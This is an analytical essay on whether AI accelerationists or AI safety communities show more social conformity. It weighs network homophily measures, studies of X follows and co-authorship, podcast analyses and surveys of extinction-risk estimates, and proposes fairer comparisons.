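One forum might publish 100 criticisms in a year, and its members might give a specific reply to 10. Another might publish 12, and its members might reply to 9. The first forum permits more dissent, but a criticism published on the second is much more likely to get an answer. The second forum's moderators might also have let through only the criticisms that members found easy to rebut, so a researcher would need to look at what they rejected.

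It can be reasonable to ignore a criticism that is poor or that someone has already answered. Researchers could ask judges to rate the quality of each criticism without knowing where it appeared, then compare the replies to criticisms of similar quality. If good criticisms from members received answers and similar ones from outsiders didn't, that would suggest that the source of a criticism affected whether it was answered.

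One comment on the 2022 deference post describes "anti-deference", which is worse than ignoring outsiders because their objections make people more confident in the view they already hold. The comment's example is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning can produce AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, hearing his objection may make people even more confident that AGI is near. The comment offers no evidence that this happens often, but an experiment could test for it by showing people the objection with and without his name. A similar experiment could show accelerationists an argument for caution with and without Yudkowsky's name.

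The adversarial collaboration was a fairly good response to criticism. When readers doubted the earlier tournament, the researchers ran a new study to test the objection instead of writing a rebuttal.

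## Who follows, cites and answers whom

A good criticism can go unanswered because nobody in the group sees it. Accelerationists or safety researchers who read only their own side may never see the best argument against their view. Researchers can look for such closed networks by counting who follows, cites and answers whom. The counting is fairly easy, but the same people can look isolated or well connected to outsiders depending on what the researchers count.

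### Ties inside and outside a camp

The simplest measure is the *E-I index*, which *Krackhardt’s EI-index* credits to Krackhardt and Stern (1988). If $E$ is the number of external ties, which link people in different groups, and $I$ is the number of internal ones, the index is

$$\frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

The E-I index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. A camp whose members direct 80 percent of their follows to each other scores −0.6.

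That score is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the groups. Suppose one camp makes up a tenth of a population and ties form at random. About 82 percent of ties would still link people in the same camp, almost all of them in the larger one, and the network would score −0.64 although nobody preferred their own side. Researchers often shuffle the camp labels to see what score chance would produce, as they can with phrases. *The E-I index uncovered* (2025), a workshop abstract, warns that people often misinterpret such tests. One danger is confusing a significant result with a large one, since even a trivial preference would be significant among a million follows.

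Another measure corrects for size directly. If $s$ is the share of a camp's ties that stay inside it, and $w$ is the camp's share of the population, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s-w}{1-w}$$

The numerator is the camp's share of internal ties minus the share expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. A score of 0 means that members choose ties as if they ignored the camps, and 1 means that they have no outside ties. If 80 percent of a camp's ties are internal, it scores 0.6 when it makes up half the population and about 0.78 when it makes up a tenth, because a smaller camp would have fewer internal ties by chance.

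Almost any group of people with something in common will score above 0, so a critic needs to know what score is normal. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), who attribute the corrected score to the sociologist James Coleman, calculated it for friendships within racial groups at 84 American schools. Their fitted curve gives about 0.52 for a group that makes up half of a school and 0.22 for one that makes up a tenth. By that standard, the larger camp's 0.6 would be unremarkable and the smaller camp's 0.78 would be very high. Teenage friendships are a rough guide to what researchers do on X, so a better comparison would be a technical dispute in which nobody suspects conformity, such as one between users of rival programming languages.

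The score also depends on which population is chosen. Safety researchers might be half of the people who argue about extinction on X, a tenth of those who post about AI, and almost none of the site's users. The same follows would then give them a score of 0.6, 0.78 or 0.8, respectively.

### Camps of unequal size

*Assortativity* describes the mixing in a whole network with one number. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed several versions. For groups, the usual one is

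$$r=\frac{\sum_i e_{ii}-\sum_i a_i b_i}{1-\sum_i a_i b_i}$$

where $e_{ii}$ is the share of all ties that stay inside group $i$, $a_i$ is the share of ties that the group sends and $b_i$ is the share it receives. Random mixing gives 0, and complete separation gives 1.

If two equally large and active camps each direct 80 percent of their follows to their own members, $r$ is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if accelerationists direct 95 percent to their own members and safety researchers 65 percent. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022) criticises the measure partly because it hides such differences between groups, and also shows that it measures homophily incorrectly when groups differ in size.

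The relative size of the camps affects $r$ even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose everyone is four times as likely to follow an account from their own camp as one from the other camp, if they come across both. With equal camps, 80 percent of follows are within a camp and $r$ is 0.6. If one camp shrinks to a fifth of the population, $r$ falls to 0.49.

Even the corrected score has this problem. In the same example, it is 0.38 for the smaller camp and 0.71 for the larger one. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) found the same bias in simulated networks, and also found that the score changes a lot when one group is more active than the other. The smaller camp's lower score is therefore not proof that its members are open-minded.

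Dividing the odds of an internal tie by the odds expected from the camp's size avoids the problem in this example:

$$\frac{s/(1-s)}{w/(1-w)}$$

The result is 4 for both camps, the same as the preference they started with. For the two camps with 80 percent internal ties, the result is 4 for the camp that makes up half the population and 36 for the camp that makes up a tenth. This calculation assumes that people come across accounts in proportion to each camp's size, but a platform's recommendations may prevent that.

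### Follows, reposts, replies and citations

A follow is a decision to pay attention to someone. A safety researcher may follow Verdon to learn from him or to monitor what he says. A repost is usually an endorsement, while a reply can be anything from thanks to an insult. A citation shows that an author thought a work was relevant, perhaps because they wanted to refute it.

People also follow each other for reasons unrelated to opinion. In *Who Follows Whom?*, Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues studied follows among 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to American voter records. Distance was the best predictor of who followed whom, and age and race mattered quite a lot. Political party had a relatively small effect, part of which arose because people follow their neighbours, who tend to vote as they do. If safety researchers live mostly in a few cities, they will likewise follow some people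 because they met them in person. A study of AI camps should therefore compare people who live in the same city and, preferably, have similar employers.

No voter records show which AI camp people belong to, so researchers would probably have to sort them by their posts, which leaves out those who say nothing. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues point out that studies that infer ideology from online behaviour are similarly biased towards politically involved people.

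People also read a wider range of posts than they like or share. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built a copy of a social media site and gave each participant two minutes with a feed balanced between left-wing and right-wing posts. The site showed only about the first 100 characters of each post, and participants had to click "Read more" to see the rest. In one British and three American studies, people's ideology predicted what they liked and shared much better than it predicted what they opened.

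An accelerationist who never reposts safety researchers may therefore still read several of them. But Barrie and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have recognised a post's politics from its first 100 characters, and that people might avoid opponents more on a real site, where a familiar name or picture can reveal the author's side at once.

Differences like these help explain why research on "echo chambers", groups that hear mainly their own opinions, is so contradictory. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 studies and analysed how the choice of measure influenced their results.

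### Friendly and hostile ties

*Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* (Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) studies more than 400,000 tweets about Zwarte Piet, a character in a Dutch winter festival whom white people traditionally play in blackface. It sorts users into supporters and opponents of the tradition by what they wrote, without looking at whom they talked to.

Only 3.5 percent of retweet ties crossed the divide (an E-I index of −0.93), but 64.5 percent of mention ties did (an index of +0.29). A researcher could therefore find two isolated camps or a lively exchange of views, depending on which type of tie they measured.

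Keuchenius and colleagues then used a machine-learning classifier to label each mention as friendly or hostile, and counted retweets as friendly. Of the ties between camps that they could classify, 81.6 percent were hostile, while 96.6 percent of ties within camps were friendly. The two sides were polarised despite frequent contact, because most of that contact was hostile.

Suppose that a group of accelerationists sends 60 of its 100 replies to outsiders and that the Dutch proportions apply. About 39 of the 40 internal replies are then friendly, compared with about 11 of the 60 outside replies. Members receive only 40 percent of all the group's replies, which makes it look open, but 78 percent of its friendly ones. The second figure is more relevant to conformity, because people are more likely to adopt the views of someone they are friendly with than of someone they insult.

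The Dutch figures for hostility may be exaggerated. The people who labelled the training examples often disagreed about whether a mention was hostile (their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the classifier's accuracy score was only 0.67 out of 1. The classifier also took into account which side each user was on, so it could have learned to label ambiguous tweets between opponents as hostile. The gap between retweets and mentions doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on judging tone.

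A few users can also make a whole camp look hostile. Supporters of Zwarte Piet tweeted roughly 2.5 times as often as opponents, and a small, very active group of them produced much of the hostility. Two thirds of supporters had no hostile outgoing ties. A study of accelerationists should therefore count the people who attack the other side as well as the attacks.

Keuchenius and colleagues argue that conflict, rather than isolation, is central to online polarisation. They draw on an older sociological theory that fighting outsiders unites a group, and that unity makes it readier to fight. If that is true of AI camps, more contact between them could increase conformity. For example, an accelerationist mocked by safety researchers may be less willing to criticise Verdon in front of them. But the Dutch data can't show whether hostility hardened people's views or people with hardened views were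 more hostile to begin with.

An exploratory comparison of AI posts on two other platforms in 2025 suggests that the tone of a mention matters in this debate too. Some users of right-leaning Truth Social cited Yudkowsky and other safety writers in good faith, while the researcher found only hostile mentions of them on left-leaning Bluesky. Counting mentions alone would have made both groups look connected to the safety communities.

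Platforms rarely record hostility in a form that researchers can use. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) points out that likes and reposts are usually visible, while downvotes are either missing or available only as totals. Researchers normally have to infer hostility from the text, as the Dutch study did, which introduces errors.

### A map of AI accounts on X

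The closest thing to a network study of the AI camps is a 2025 map by a participant in a fellowship on AI and human reasoning. The participant hand-picked about 50 X accounts that seemed focused on high-quality discussion of AI, then added others by looking at who followed whom. The accounts were ranked with a method like the one Google first used for web pages, so a follow from an important account counted for more. A language model checked that each account was about AI.

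For the top 740 or so accounts, the author collected up to 1,000 recent posts each, about 400,000 in total. A language model summarised each person's views, and the author used the summaries to sort the accounts into five groups:

| Group | Main view |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI could be catastrophic, but good institutions and technical safeguards can make it safe |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so governments should agree to stop building it |
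| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Scaling up is the best route to AGI, and developers can solve safety problems along the way |
| Open Source Democratizers | The main danger is a few closed companies controlling AI |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models won't become AGI, and present harms deserve more attention |

The post that presents the map doesn't report a homophily score, but a researcher with the underlying follow lists could calculate one by counting how many of each group's follows go to its own members and how many go to each of the other four groups. The groups are well suited to this because they are based on what people wrote. Grouping accounts by whom they followed would have made most ties internal by construction.

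The researcher would still have to decide which groups to combine. Suppose the Safety Establishment makes up 20 percent of accounts and the High P(doom)ers 10 percent, and that 40 percent of the Establishment's follows go to its own members and 30 percent to the High P(doom)ers. The Establishment's corrected score is 0.25 if it is treated as a separate group, and 0.57 if the two groups count as one camp. Either choice is defensible, because the groups agree about the danger but disagree about whether to keep building.

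Who appears on the map also depends on the 50 starting accounts, and this dependence is stronger when the camps are more closed. For example, two camps could be equally large while 40 of the 50 starting accounts belong to the safety camp. If everyone directs 80 percent of their follows to their own camp, 68 percent of the follows from the starting accounts go to safety accounts, and the figure falls to 61 percent at the next step. If everyone directs 95 percent of their follows to their own camp, the imbalance fades more slowly, from 77 to 74 percent.

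A starting list weighted towards one camp could also make the camps look friendlier to each other than they are. Accelerationists who get onto the map because safety researchers follow them are probably the ones who talk to safety researchers. To test this, an accelerationist and a sceptic could each choose 50 starting accounts and repeat the process. The accounts that appeared on all three maps would depend least on who chose the starting list.

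The author also removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, because such accounts were too popular to be informative. This makes sense for finding specialists, but if people in every camp follow the heads of the big AI companies, it also makes the camps look more separate. Another option is to keep these accounts and adjust for their popularity. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a survey of measures, includes one that weights each tie by the popularity of the account that receives it.

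The groups depend on the quality of the language model's summaries, which may make people look more alike than they are, as in the podcast study. The Paradigm Skeptics group is doubtful because it combines people who think AGI is far off with people who worry about bias and exploited workers, and someone could easily hold the first view without the second. Before using the groups to study conformity, a researcher should have people read a sample of the accounts and sort them without seeing the model's answers.

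### Safety and ethics researchers

The best published figures on ties are for research papers rather than social media. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find papers on safety (topics such as deceptive AI and existential risk) and ethics (topics such as bias and accountability).

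The study can show how separate two groups of AI critics are, but it doesn't compare optimists with pessimists, because both groups are worried about AI. It also illustrates what a similar study of the AI risk camps would have to get right.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were within safety, and of those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2 percent were within ethics. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but is included in both fields' figures. For example, 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between the fields would give almost exactly these percentages.

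The three figures are consistent only if the calculation leaves out everyone who worked on both subjects. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers, 51 percent were "mixed", 27 percent worked purely on safety and 22 percent purely on ethics. So the claim that four in five collaborations stay within one field applies to the specialists, who made up less than half of these authors. The "mixed" label is broad, though, since someone with ten safety papers could receive it by matching one ethics keyword.

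A reader can also calculate scores corrected for size. A paper by two safety researchers is an internal tie for both of them, so it should count twice when calculating what share of the average researcher's ties are internal. Counted this way, about 85 percent of the safety specialists' ties and 81 percent of the ethics specialists' ties are internal. After correcting for size, both fields score about 0.66, so neither is noticeably more closed than the other. Including the mixed authors might change this considerably.

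Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers and found that 58 percent of these chains passed through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. They then removed the authors with the most collaborators and repeated the calculation. For comparison, they did the same after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random.

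| Authors removed | Through top 1%, real labels | Through top 1%, shuffled | Through top 5%, real labels | Through top 5%, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Roytburg and Miller say the links collapse far faster than in their comparison networks. But the figures fall in much the same way when the labels are shuffled. Most of the fragility seems to arise because a few prolific authors connect everybody in the network, whatever their subject, so two randomly chosen halves of these researchers would depend on the same people.

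The share of researcher pairs who are connected is better evidence of a divide, and it shows a real but modest gap. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled.

Even a large gap might have an ordinary explanation. People write papers with colleagues who share their methods, and a specialist in testing models for deception may have little to contribute to a study of hiring software. Comparing safety and ethics with two other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition, would show how much separation is normal. Researchers who never write together may also know each other's work well. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they considered citations a noisier sign of engagement, but both measures would be useful for studying conformity.

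### Getting the data

Studying accelerationists means studying X, where their movement began, and data from X are hard to share. Keuchenius and colleagues published their code but not the tweets they collected or the users' identities, because of X's terms of service and European privacy law. The data included people's political opinions, which could expose them to harm. Repeating the full analysis requires downloading the tweets again using their identification numbers. Tweets that users have since deleted may be impossible to recover. This is a particular problem for research on conformity, because people who change their minds may delete what they used to say.

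Collecting new data can also leave gaps. For their British study, Barrie and colleagues used a third-party program to try to collect up to 3,200 recent posts from each of 2,729 election candidates with X usernames. They obtained data for 1,603 candidates (59 percent). If one AI camp's accounts were harder to collect than the other's, a comparison could be misleading even if the researcher treated every available account the same way. A cap on the number of posts also distorts the comparison, because 1,000 posts might cover several years for one person and only a few months for another.

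Research papers are much easier to obtain. Roytburg and Miller used DBLP and the ACL Anthology, two open catalogues of computer science papers, and filled in missing summaries from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview. They released their code and filtered data, so other researchers could put the mixed authors back in or try different keywords.

The X map's creator also collected posts from LessWrong, the EA Forum and Substack, and ranked the websites they linked to. A researcher could use such posts to see how often safety writers link to an accelerationist's essay, and whether they recommend or mock it.

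These open sources cover people who write papers and long posts, so they are likely to describe the safety communities better than the accelerationists. A researcher could help correct this by surveying members of both camps, asking them to upload the list of accounts they follow and report their P(doom) privately. The volunteers wouldn't be typical of their camps, but they would have consented, and the researcher would have the same kind of data from each side.

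## Whether optimist camps score differently from safety communities

The same imbalance affects all five markers. Safety researchers often survey themselves. In February 2026, for example, before an invitation-only summit on existential risk, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, posted on the EA Forum, polled about 60 people in the field on extinction, disempowerment and AGI dates. Nobody appears to have asked accelerationists the same questions, so the optimist column below relies on forecasters, podcast guests and the rules of Reddit forums.

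| Marker | Best data for safety communities | Best data for optimist camps | Which way it points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered estimates | 59 summit attendees, from 5 to 95%; 11 concerned forecasters | 11 sceptical forecasters, mostly superforecasters | Optimists closer together in percentage points, slightly further apart in log-odds | Very little, because organisers chose the forecasters by their views |
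| Correlated beliefs | About seven safety researchers in Field's survey; a correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and risk at the summit | No separate figures | Neither way | None |
| Shared phrasing and arguments | Pessimistic podcast guests; two entries share an argument 5.1% of the time | Optimistic guests on the same podcast; 3.3% | Pessimists slightly more alike | Little, because one host chose the guests |
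| Deference and dissent | 91 forum users who named the people they deferred to | Entry rules of two pro-AI subreddits | Optimist forums exclude opponents; deference unknown | Little |
| Closed networks | Co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers | A map of X accounts with no homophily score | Neither way | None |

At the summit, people who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates (a correlation of −0.25), which is the kind of within-camp link the second marker requires. With only 59 people, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero.

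The podcast is the only source in the table where researchers applied one method to both sides' own words. Koçak and colleagues also studied what guests said about jobs and human relationships, and the optimists' variety extends beyond extinction to these topics. On jobs, they found 25 distinct mechanisms behind 66 optimistic conclusions and 13 behind 36 pessimistic ones. On relationships, they found 21 behind 36 optimistic conclusions and 14 behind 29 pessimistic ones. The optimists had slightly more mechanisms per conclusion on both topics, even though they drew more conclusions and a larger set should contain more repeats.

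But the optimists also had the most popular single argument, which was that automating routine tasks moves people up to better work. Eighteen of their reasoning chains about jobs, from 17 speakers, relied on it, for 66 conclusions. The most common pessimistic argument about extinction had 14 chains for 106 conclusions. Whether a critic calls the optimists varied or repetitive could therefore depend on whether the critic counts different arguments or looks for a favourite one.

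### The case against the optimist camps

The accusation that optimists conform more is mostly about e/acc, which began as a joke, spread through profile tags and has a name that mocks its opponents. The New Atlantis argues that it caught on among technologists who had nothing to do with AI because it gave them a way to counter public fears about the tech industry as a whole. A programmer who joined for that reason chose a side before considering any argument about extinction.

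If accelerationists reject whatever safety researchers favour, they will end up with the same set of beliefs without any of them having reasoned their way to it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is up with e/acc* thinks something like this happened, and that many accelerationists were political rivals of the side worried about AI who "instinctively inverted" its positions. This is testable because safety researchers sometimes change their minds. If they began to support the open release of powerful models and accelerationists then turned against it, rivalry would explain the accelerationists' view better than any principle about openness.

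In that post, which also appeared on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace noticed that e/acc seems to combine two incompatible ideas. One is that AI will be incredibly powerful and ought to replace us because it is better than us. The other is that AI will be so ordinary, or so slow to arrive, that it is safe. Both lead to the demand for faster development. People who agree on a demand but contradict each other about the reasons may well have settled on the demand first.

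Status may have mattered too. One commenter recalled that the investors Garry Tan and Marc Andreessen once promoted e/acc. Another said that its large London meet-ups no longer exist, but that similar, smaller ones continue under different names, so perhaps people only got tired of the label. If their enthusiasm for faster AI had faded along with it, that would suggest they had wanted approval.

The best reply is Grace's own suggestion that e/acc may hardly exist as a shared worldview. The "three or so" accelerationists she had talked to each had their own unusual views. She suspects the movement looks bigger than it is because it annoys people in AI safety, journalists need an opponent to quote, and trolls enjoy playing the villain. A commenter who identifies with e/acc described it as a decentralised group whose members sometimes have vastly different beliefs. Another commenter thought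 that far more people agree with e/acc than use the name, and that they lack a cohesive ideology because they don't spend hours on forums discussing why AI is good. If so, they have had few opportunities to learn a package of beliefs from each other.

This is a good defence of optimists in general and a weaker one of e/acc. Three people is a very small sample, and Grace, who was also the lead author of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, isn't a neutral observer. People with unusual reasons can still have taken their conclusion from the same source. The joke matters less than critics suppose, because "P(doom)" also began partly as a joke.

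### The case against the safety communities

The mechanism behind the opposite accusation is better documented. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities, which they think reinforce each other: running forums and giving career advice, forecasting AI, doing safety research, and holding prize competitions.

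The argument begins with an imaginary computer science student who wonders about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. She gets a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Nobody bullies her at any stage, but her friends were worried about AI before she was, and so were the people who shaped her reading and her idea of a good career.

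Safety researchers also built much of their intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says this freed them from academia's baggage and perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. An academic referee who doubts a paper's premise is irritating, but may be the only reader who questions it.

One critic of the summit survey said its organisers had selected heavily for people with "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views. Constellation and Trajan House are shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford, and the use of their names for a set of beliefs suggests that the people who hold those beliefs may be concentrated in a few places. The critic complained of an echo chamber in which the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of its central figures, polled them, and presented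 the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic estimated that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

Some of the answers fit this complaint. The attendees disagreed widely about extinction, but half of them put the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2036. According to another commenter, when AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about the full automation of work, the middle half of the answers ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. Some of the gap arises because AI Impacts asked a stricter question, more than two years earlier, but the commenter thought the difference in who answered explained most of it. On resources, the attendees agreed most firmly that the field should do more about people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the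 59 wanted more work on this, and several widely read memos had recommended it.

Concentrated funding can make a field more uniform without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 100 people apply for grants and half are worried about extinction. If a funder supports 40 percent of the worried applicants and 10 percent of the others, it funds 20 worried people and 5 who aren't, so 80 percent of the new researchers are worried. The funder may have sincerely tried to back the best proposals. The next year's applicants will still find a field where worry is normal, and some may adjust their views to fit.

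The forecaster Nuño Sempere noted in 2023 that a community has spent years looking for arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable community has looked as hard for arguments that it isn't. Suppose the possible arguments on both sides are equally good on average, and their persuasiveness follows a bell curve. The best of 100 arguments will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10 only about 1.5. A fair-minded newcomer who compares the best argument from each side will then find the worried side clearly more convincing, only because more people searched for its arguments.

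### What safety researchers can say back

The summit's organiser replied below the survey to the charge of an echo chamber. According to the organiser, attendees' votes soon determined which memos got priority, some memos that the organisers had highlighted received fewer votes than others, and many people had probably completed the survey before reading any memos. The organiser admitted not having the full data on this. If the organisers recorded when each person responded, they could compare people who answered before the memos appeared with those who answered afterwards.

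The attendees also leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the field's original concern. Those who expected AGI after 2032 accounted for almost all of this, while those with shorter timelines leaned the other way. People repeating a shared doctrine would be unlikely to vote this way. Another commenter listed five groups outside the Berkeley and Oxford cluster that also claim to care about existential risk, including campaigners for a pause and people around Anthropic, whom the commenter considered more favourable to racing ahead.

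*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, reports more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. But the interviewer asked people to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others, so their answers may have been more varied than the views they usually act on.

The most serious weakness in the case is that it doesn't compare safety researchers with similar communities in depth, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge. Cancer researchers also have student societies, career advisers, prizes and a few dominant funders, and they mostly agree that cancer is dangerous. Such channels of influence are common in both healthy and conformist fields, so finding them in AI safety is only weak evidence of conformity.

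Sempere's argument is harder to answer, but it describes an uneven search for evidence more than pressure to agree. The uneven search amounts to social reinforcement only if people fail to allow for it. Companies that sell AI also have strong reasons to look for reassuring arguments, and plenty of money to do so.

### Money and careers

Each camp accuses the other of being paid to hold its beliefs. Investors, founders and engineers with shares in AI companies stand to gain from light regulation. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found that those working in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were about as likely as other researchers to say that most people don't understand the potential risks, so they aren't simply dismissing the subject.

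On the safety side, a researcher who lives on grants for preventing catastrophe would need a new job if everyone decided catastrophe was unlikely. The investor David Sacks has complained of a "doomer industrial complex". In Fortune (2025), a defender of effective altruism named Adelstein replied that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right that their agreement doesn't count against the risk, but the money still affects how much weight an outsider should give to the number of worried researchers.

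Incentives to sound worried or optimistic don't divide neatly between the camps. One summit attendee complained that most AI safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies. A young safety researcher who hopes to work at one of these companies has a reason to sound worried enough to be useful, but not so worried that she seems to want the company shut down. A company that calls its product dangerous may frighten regulators, but it also tells investors that the product is powerful.

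People who change jobs usually change both their colleagues and their financial interests, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. A researcher could compare shareholders and non-shareholders on the same team, such as employees and long-term contractors, because they share the same colleagues. If only the shareholders play down the risk, money is the likelier explanation. If both groups do, the influence of their colleagues or the company's hiring would be worth investigating.

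### Who counts as an optimist

A third position is that nobody can yet say which side conforms more, partly because different rows of the table cover different groups of optimists. The superforecasters in the first row may not want to speed up AI, and nobody recorded the P(doom) of the Reddit users in the fourth. Few people are likely to belong to both groups.

The same person can count as a pessimist when sorted by worry and an optimist when sorted by how fast they want AI developed. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1 percent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The same individuals needn't have given both answers, but some people certainly hold both views. A "pro-AI" commenter on Grace's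 post couldn't rule out bad outcomes, thought major catastrophes possible, and opposed banning technology no matter what. Another commenter pointed out that someone with a high P(doom) might favour speed if they thought nothing could lower it.

Surveys of the safety communities also conflict. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists in AE Studio's survey considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. A commenter disputed this with data from the larger EA Survey, in which AI risk and biosecurity came first among more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations and among about 800 doing direct work. A critic could make the movement look more or less united around AI by choosing which survey to cite.

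### Questions written by one side

Field's nine statements were based on objections that researchers raised when an interviewer presented standard arguments for existential risk. Sceptics could therefore say how much they agreed with those objections, but not what they would have talked about if the discussion hadn't started from those arguments.

An EA Forum post, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, has a more extreme example, an 11-point scale on which users could mark what personal behaviour they consider acceptable. It runs from working on making AI more capable at one of the less safe companies to only donating to or working on a pause. The points in between make fine distinctions about whether one may invest in AI companies, pay for AI or use it free of charge. Accelerationists who think speeding up AI is a moral duty can only choose the first point, as can those who merely see no harm in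 it, so they would appear unanimous despite having very different opinions.

The form of a question affects how much respondents seem to agree. According to Field, roughly 40 percent of respondents to AI Impacts' survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. These results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts' approach. O'Donovan's team explains in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they valued the answers as evidence of how researchers currently perceive risk, not as predictions.

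Written answers give people more ways to disagree than a single probability does, which matters when measuring conformity. The researchers' written answers fell into about 50 categories, and the largest, malicious use, contained only 10.6 percent of the answers. A question about the probability of extinction would have produced only one number from each researcher, and many of those numbers would have been close together.

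A fairer questionnaire would take half its statements from each camp. Accelerationists might contribute "delaying AI by a year will cost many lives" or "a few companies controlling AI is more dangerous than everyone having it". Safety researchers' answers to those might cluster more tightly than accelerationists' answers. The researcher would also have to check that each statement means the same thing to both sides. "AI will soon be extremely powerful" expresses fear in one camp and hope in the other, so including it in a scale of worry would make accelerationists' scores meaningless.

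### Who produces the data

Most of the data come from people close to the safety communities or from projects a safety funder paid for. Much of the rest comes from critics of those communities. Ahmed, for instance, developed her study with colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy.

| Data | Who produced or funded it | Position in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Forecasting Research Institute, with money from Open Philanthropy | Safety funder; organisers recruited both sides |
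| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI Impacts | Focused on existential risk |
| Surveys of AI risk researchers, 2020 and 2021 | People working in the field | Safety |
| Survey on deference, 2022 | EA Forum users | Safety |
| Survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists, 2024 | AE Studio | Works on alignment |
| Survey of 111 experts, 2025 | Field, on a Cambridge AI safety fellowship | Safety |
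| Summit survey, 2026 | Organisers of a summit run by the Centre for Effective Altruism | Safety |
| Podcast study, 2026 | Koçak and colleagues, at three business schools | No evident side |
| Survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 2026 | O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London | Critical of the focus on existential risk |
| Study of AI safety's culture, 2024 | Ahmed and colleagues | Analyses safety communities from outside |

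No accelerationist produced any of these figures, but that doesn't make them wrong. The adversarial collaboration's organisers published every forecast, and the summit's organisers published a survey that their critics promptly used against them. The critics have preferences too, since O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. These preferences mainly affected which questions people asked and whom they asked.

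Frequent surveys also make critics more likely to find apparent conformity in a group. Suppose each survey of an ordinary group has a 20 percent chance of finding something that looks like conformity. After six surveys, the chance of at least one such finding is 74 percent, while a group that nobody surveys will have none. Surveys can also produce evidence of disagreement, so safety researchers can cite the spread of the summit's estimates, while accelerationists have nothing similar to cite in their own defence.

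### The missing survey

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published survey of self-identified accelerationists or techno-optimists. Technology founders would be a rough substitute, but the surveys of them ask about business. The investment firm Elevation Capital surveyed 90 start-up chief executives, nearly all of them founders, about how they invest in and use AI. BriefGlance's *Founders Face AI Threat as Startup Failure Realities Endure* (2026), a weak source, reports that half of founders see AI as the main threat to their company's existence. Neither source shows whether founders think AI threatens humanity's existence.

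The two camps can't yet be ranked by conformity, because that would require asking both the same questions at about the same time. The existing data do rule out some of the cruder accusations. Safety researchers don't all give the same P(doom), and the podcast's optimists don't all make the same argument. There is better evidence of conformity in the safety communities, but largely because more people have studied them.

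The easiest first step would be to ask accelerationists the summit's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, word for word. If 59 answered, and the log-odds in each group roughly followed a bell curve, the comparison would have a four in five chance of detecting a difference in spread if one group's spread were about 45 percent wider than the other's. A few hundred people in each group would be much better.

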